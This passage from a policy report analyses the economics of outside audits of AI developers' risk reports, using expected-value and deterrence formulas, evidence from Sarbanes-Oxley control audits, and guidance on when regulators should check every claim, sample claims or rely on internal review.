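Here *p* is the chance that the claim contains a material error, *d* is the check's detection rate, and *L* is the loss that people can avoid if they learn of the error in time.

Suppose a risk report has a 5% chance of containing a material error, an audit would find half of such errors, and acting on the finding would avoid a $100 million loss. The audit is worth 0.05 × 0.5 × $100 million, or $2.5 million. If it costs $1 million, the net benefit is $1.5 million.

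If the audit finds nothing, a second one is worth less. Out of 1,000 such reports, 50 would contain an error, and the first audit would find 25 of them. The remaining 25 errors would be among 975 reports with clean results, so the chance of an error is now about 2.6%. The same calculation gives the value of further audits:

| Audit | Chance of an error beforehand | Detection rate | Gross value | Pays at $1 million? |
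|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 50% | $2.5 million | Yes |
| Second, independent | 2.6% | 50% | $1.3 million | Yes |
| Third, independent | 1.3% | 50% | $0.65 million | No |
| Second, using the same data as the first | 2.6% | 20% | $0.5 million | No |

A second auditor who relies on the same data will probably overlook many of the same errors. In this example, that overlap reduces the second audit's value more than the falling chance of an error does. Improving the first audit can also be better than buying another. If deeper access raised its detection rate from 50% to 80%, its value would rise by $1.5 million, slightly more than the independent second audit is worth.

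The result depends heavily on whether anyone acts on the findings. If there is only a 40% chance that the company or a regulator would respond to a bad finding, the first audit's value falls to $1 million and it just breaks even. In the Gujarat experiment, too, honest reports changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act. Late findings are also worth less, because one that arrives after half the damage is done can prevent at most the other half.

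The example also assumes that auditors never raise false alarms. If they wrongly objected to 5% of sound reports and each objection caused a delay costing $10 million, false alarms would cost an average of $475,000 per audit. But the formula also leaves out lasting improvements. For example, METR's questions led Anthropic to change its practices in 2025, which could benefit later reports too.

### False assurance

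A clean audit can make a missed error more harmful. Customers may give a model access to more sensitive systems, and managers may relax other safeguards. If people would lose an extra amount *E* because they trusted a mistaken clean result, the net value of an audit that costs *C* is:

net value = p × d × L − p × (1 − d) × E − C

With an extra loss of $60 million, the first audit in the example has an expected false-assurance cost of 0.05 × 0.5 × $60 million, or $1.5 million, which cancels its net benefit. If the auditor found only 20% of errors, even a free audit would do more harm than good, because its gross value would be $1 million and its false-assurance cost $2.4 million. With these figures, a free audit is better than none only if the auditor finds more than 37.5% of errors.

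The cheapest audits are not always a safe place to start. A superficial audit is useful if readers understand how little it covers, but it can be harmful if a company presents it as proof of safety. Brundage and colleagues call an audit system that loses its quality in this way a "checkbox exercise."

Even a thorough audit can give false assurance once the system changes. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when any of them changes. For example, an auditor could state that a finding about a model's hacking ability applies only to the tested version with its current tools. If the developer then gave the model a new way to run code, customers would know that the finding had expired.

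### Random checks and deterrence

Checks can also prevent errors by making dishonesty unprofitable. In 1979 the economist Robert Townsend analysed investors who can learn how a business has done only by paying to inspect its books. In his basic model, the business owes a fixed sum, and the investor inspects only if the business reports that it can't pay in full. The investor saves money by inspecting only the reports that a dishonest business would have reason to make. For AI, such reports would include claims that a model is safe or has stayed below a danger threshold, while an admission that it has crossed one needs less scrutiny.

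Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in 1989 that random inspections can keep people honest at a lower cost than inspecting every report of a given kind. A developer that cares only about money will report honestly if the expected penalty exceeds what it would gain by misreporting:

q × d × F > G

Here *q* is the probability of a check, *d* is the detection rate, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain. Suppose a false report would bring in $10 million, a check would expose it half the time, and exposure would cost the company $50 million. The expected penalty reaches $10 million when *q* is 40%, so the regulator has to check slightly more than 40% of reports. If ten developers each submit one report a year and a check costs $1 million, the regulator could check about four reports and save about $6 million a year compared with checking all ten. If a better check had a detection rate of 80%,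 the threshold for *q* would fall to 25%, and the regulator would spend less overall as long as each check cost less than $1.6 million.

A $1 million fine alone could not deter a $10 million gain, because the company would keep $9 million even if every false report were exposed. If damage to its reputation also cost the company $49 million in lost contracts, the total penalty would be $50 million, and checking 40% of reports would again be enough. If it lost less than $19 million in business, even checking every report would not deter it, given a 50% chance of detecting a false one.

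Customers can punish a developer for a false report only if they learn about it, so keeping audit results secret makes reputational damage a weaker deterrent. If customers react as badly to an honest mistake as to a lie, companies also have a reason to hide their mistakes. A regulator could preserve the incentive to be open by reserving the heaviest penalties for concealment.

Deterrence has limits in frontier AI because the gains from a false report can be so large. Suppose a false report would let a company earn $1 billion from an early launch. Even if every report were checked, a check that catches half of false reports would deter the company only if the penalty were more than $2 billion. A check before release is more practical in such cases because it can prevent the gain.

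The threat of random checks must also stay credible. Once developers report honestly, the checks find little, and a government looking for savings may cancel them. Developers would then have a reason to misreport again. A law setting a minimum number of checks would help, provided nobody outside the regulator knows in advance which reports it will check.

Fear of exposure may persuade managers to spend more on internal review, though it can't directly prevent a mistake that nobody at the company has noticed. If random audits reduced the chance of an error in every report from 5% to 3%, the reduction would be worth $2 million per report in the earlier example, including the reports nobody audited.

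### Evidence from audits of financial controls

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the managers of every company listed in the United States to assess whether its controls over financial reporting work. Since 2004, larger companies have also had to pay an outside auditor to test these controls and give an opinion on them. Small companies and many newly listed ones are exempt from the outside test, so researchers can study what it adds to the managers' assessment.

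*Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), by GAO, the audit agency that serves Congress, examined 98 companies that became subject to the requirement between 2019 and 2023. Audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change, and by another $47,000 the year after. Auditors don't bill separately for testing the controls, so some of the increase may have had other causes. In 2019, the SEC, the US securities regulator, had estimated the total cost at $210,000 per company per year. Another estimate it cites, which includes staff and consultants, goes as high as $759,000 for the first year.

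Costs can also rise after a requirement takes effect. One company director told GAO that the time auditors spent testing controls had grown from 3,000 hours in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, while fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The audit standard had not changed since 2007, and the director blamed the increase on inspectors' growing demands for documentation. This company may not be typical, since GAO's own sample showed no significant change in fees from 2019 to 2023.

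Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated that the exemption for small companies saved them $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. But some of the companies failed to report and fix weak controls, which reduced their operating performance by an estimated total of $719 million. The failure to disclose these weaknesses also delayed an estimated $935 million fall in their market value.

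The lost performance alone was almost twice the savings. The $935 million is harder to count as a loss to society, because investors who sold before the fall gained at the expense of those who bought. The estimates also depend on identifying companies with undisclosed weaknesses, which nobody could observe directly.

Investors in very small companies seem to have preferred the exemption. The SEC cites a 2007 study by Ivy Zhang that used postponements of the requirement as a natural experiment. Otherwise similar companies got extensions of different lengths because their financial years ended on different dates. Among companies with a median value of $22 million, those with longer extensions gained 1.3% in market value relative to the others, or roughly $290,000 for the median company. Among companies with a median value of $509 million, the difference was not statistically significant. Part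 of an audit's cost is fixed, so an audit takes a larger share of a small company's money.

GAO describes a 2023 study of companies that later had to correct unreliable accounts. Outside auditors had warned of ineffective controls beforehand at 34% of these companies and given the other 66% a favourable opinion. Most favourable opinions overall may still have been right, because the study looked only at companies whose accounts turned out to be wrong. But a detection rate of about a third, in a mature field with agreed standards, makes the 50% in the AI example look optimistic. At 34%, the first audit in that example would be worth $1.7 million.

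SEC figures quoted by GAO show how often companies had to make material corrections to their accounts:

| Companies | Outside audit of controls required? | Average yearly rate, 2014–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Small | No | 2.5% |
| Medium-sized | Yes | 2.7% |
| Large | Yes | 1.5% |
| Newly listed, with growing businesses | No | 4.0% |

The small exempt companies made corrections about as often as the medium-sized ones with audits, but this is weak evidence that the audits achieved little. A company's size and age also affect how often it makes corrections, and a company with weaker checks may report fewer corrections because it finds fewer of its errors. Comparing AI developers by the number of incidents they disclose would have the same problem.

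Policymakers still disagree about which companies should have to pay for these audits. In May 2026 the SEC proposed exempting another 1,596 companies, about 60% of those now covered. This was still a proposal in September, according to *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework* (2026) from the CAQ, the accounting firms' trade body. The SEC cautions that auditors now give controls more attention in ordinary financial audits, so the separate opinion may cost less and achieve less than the older studies found.

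The finding that applies best to AI is that an outside check of managers' claims can be worth its cost and still miss most serious problems. The burden on small companies should carry over too, since any auditor needs time to learn how a company works. The dollar benefits do not carry over, because accounting has agreed rules for what counts as an error, and researchers can use later corrections to identify which audit opinions were wrong. AI auditing has neither, and the losses it is meant to prevent could be far larger and fall on people who never dealt with the developer.

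### If the probabilities are guesses

Nobody knows how often developers' risk reports contain material errors. Suppose experts agree only that the chance is between 1% and 10%, that an audit would find between 20% and 70% of errors, and that the avoidable loss is between $10 million and $1 billion. The audit could be worth anything from $20,000 to $70 million. A developer could choose low estimates to avoid an audit, and an auditor looking for work could choose high ones.

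It often helps to work backwards from the price. An audit breaks even when:

p = C / (d × L)

If an audit costs $1 million, detects an error 50% of the time, and avoids a $100 million loss when it does, it breaks even when the chance of an error is 2%. Two experts who put that chance at 4% and 8% should both buy the audit. If one of them put it at 1% instead, their estimates would lead to different decisions, so they would know to investigate that disagreement before deciding.

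Comparing two audits of the same claim requires even less agreement. Suppose one costs $400,000 and finds 30% of errors, while the other costs $1 million and finds 50%. The more expensive audit finds an extra 20% of errors for an extra $600,000, so it is the better choice if the expected avoidable loss, p × L, exceeds $3 million. If that loss is between about $1.3 million and $3 million, the cheaper audit is better, and below about $1.3 million neither is worth its cost. The experts need to agree only on which range the loss falls into.

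Better records would improve the estimates. Auditors could publish how many material errors they find and at what cost, and measure detection rates by planting known errors. Correction rates in financial accounts, between 1.5% and 4%, are the kind of evidence that AI lacks, but they are little guide to how often AI risk reports are wrong.

The guesses are least reliable for catastrophes. A 0.1% chance of losing $100 billion has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $100 million, but many people would pay more to avoid the small chance of the larger loss, especially if it included deaths. A regulator could choose a minimum detection rate for such risks and then look for the cheapest way to achieve it. It would still have to judge how much safety is worth, but it could do so openly instead of hiding that judgement in a dollar figure.

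### If the developer pays and the public gains

A developer deciding whether to buy an audit has little financial reason to count losses that would fall on others. If it would bear only $20 million of the $100 million loss in the example, the first audit is worth $2.5 million to society but only $0.5 million to the developer, which would refuse to pay $1 million for it. Voluntary audits will therefore be too rare, even if developers calculate correctly, unless the audits bring them other benefits, such as customers' trust.

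Listed companies have behaved much as this argument predicts. According to the SEC, fewer than 6% of companies exempt from the audit of financial controls chose to have one in 2024. Most presumably thought it would cost them more than it was worth. But the SEC warns that companies may ignore benefits to outsiders, such as investors' greater confidence in the market. So low uptake is weak evidence that the audits are not worth having.

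This is a reason for governments to require audits, or for customers and insurers to demand them. Making developers liable for more of the damage they cause would also help. In the example, a developer that had to bear more than $40 million of the loss would buy the audit. But liability works poorly for losses larger than the company could pay.

A regulator can also require too much checking. If it doesn't pay for the audits it orders, it may ignore the fees, the delays and the time they take from scarce experts, and keep adding checks that find very little. It should have to publish how much money and time developers and auditors spend on each kind of check, and how often the check leads to a correction. If a check led to no corrections for several years, the regulator could plant errors to find out whether the reports were accurate or the check was weak.

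### When to check everything, sample or rely on internal review

| Approach | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Check every claim | There are few claims, an error could be disastrous, and somebody can still act on the result | A new flagship model can't help a novice make a biological weapon |
| Check a random sample | There are many similar claims, and exposure would cost the developer more than it could gain | The developer's monitoring system reviewed all agent runs |
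| Rely mainly on internal review | The avoidable loss is small, and an outside auditor has recently tested the internal team | A minor update left an ordinary benchmark score unchanged |

An outside check on a claim about disasters is worth its cost even when the claim is very unlikely to be wrong. If an error would lead to an avoidable loss of $10 billion, a $1 million audit that finds half of all errors breaks even when the chance of an error is 0.02%. Checking only a random sample of these claims would be a false economy, because one unchecked error could cost more than thousands of audits. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest higher assurance levels where stakeholders are more concerned about a risk or the company has a strong incentive to cut corners.

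When the regulator checks only a sample of claims, it can set the sampling rate with the deterrence formula, then check claims that favour the developer more often than those that do not. Every kind of claim should have some chance of being checked, or developers will learn which kinds they can safely exaggerate. After finding a serious error, the regulator could check all of the developer's similar claims for a year. This would show whether the error was isolated, and the prospect of these checks would add to the penalty for misreporting.

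Relying on internal review makes sense when the expected loss is too small to justify the available audits. An audit that costs $1 million and has a 50% detection rate is not worth buying if the expected avoidable loss is below $2 million, but a cheaper check might be. If a specialist could find 20% of errors by comparing records for $50,000, that check would be worth buying once the expected loss exceeded $250,000. Doing the cheaper check first also helps in deciding whether to buy the audit, since an unexplained gap in the records would raise the estimated chance of a material error.

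Small developers need cheaper checks, but not necessarily fewer. A $1 million audit would cost 10% of yearly revenue for a company that earns $10 million, compared with 0.2% for one at the $500 million threshold in the Illinois law. If the smaller company has built a model with one dangerous ability, a public body could pay for an audit of that ability and leave the rest to the company's internal review.

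Lawmakers should also avoid imposing the whole cost at a single threshold. The SEC cites a study that found unusually many US companies just below three thresholds for stricter disclosure rules between 1992 and 2018, mainly because they had borrowed money instead of issuing shares. An AI developer could stay below a threshold for revenue or computing power. If the requirements increased in steps, from a check of one critical claim to a full audit, a growing company would have less to gain by staying just below the next step.
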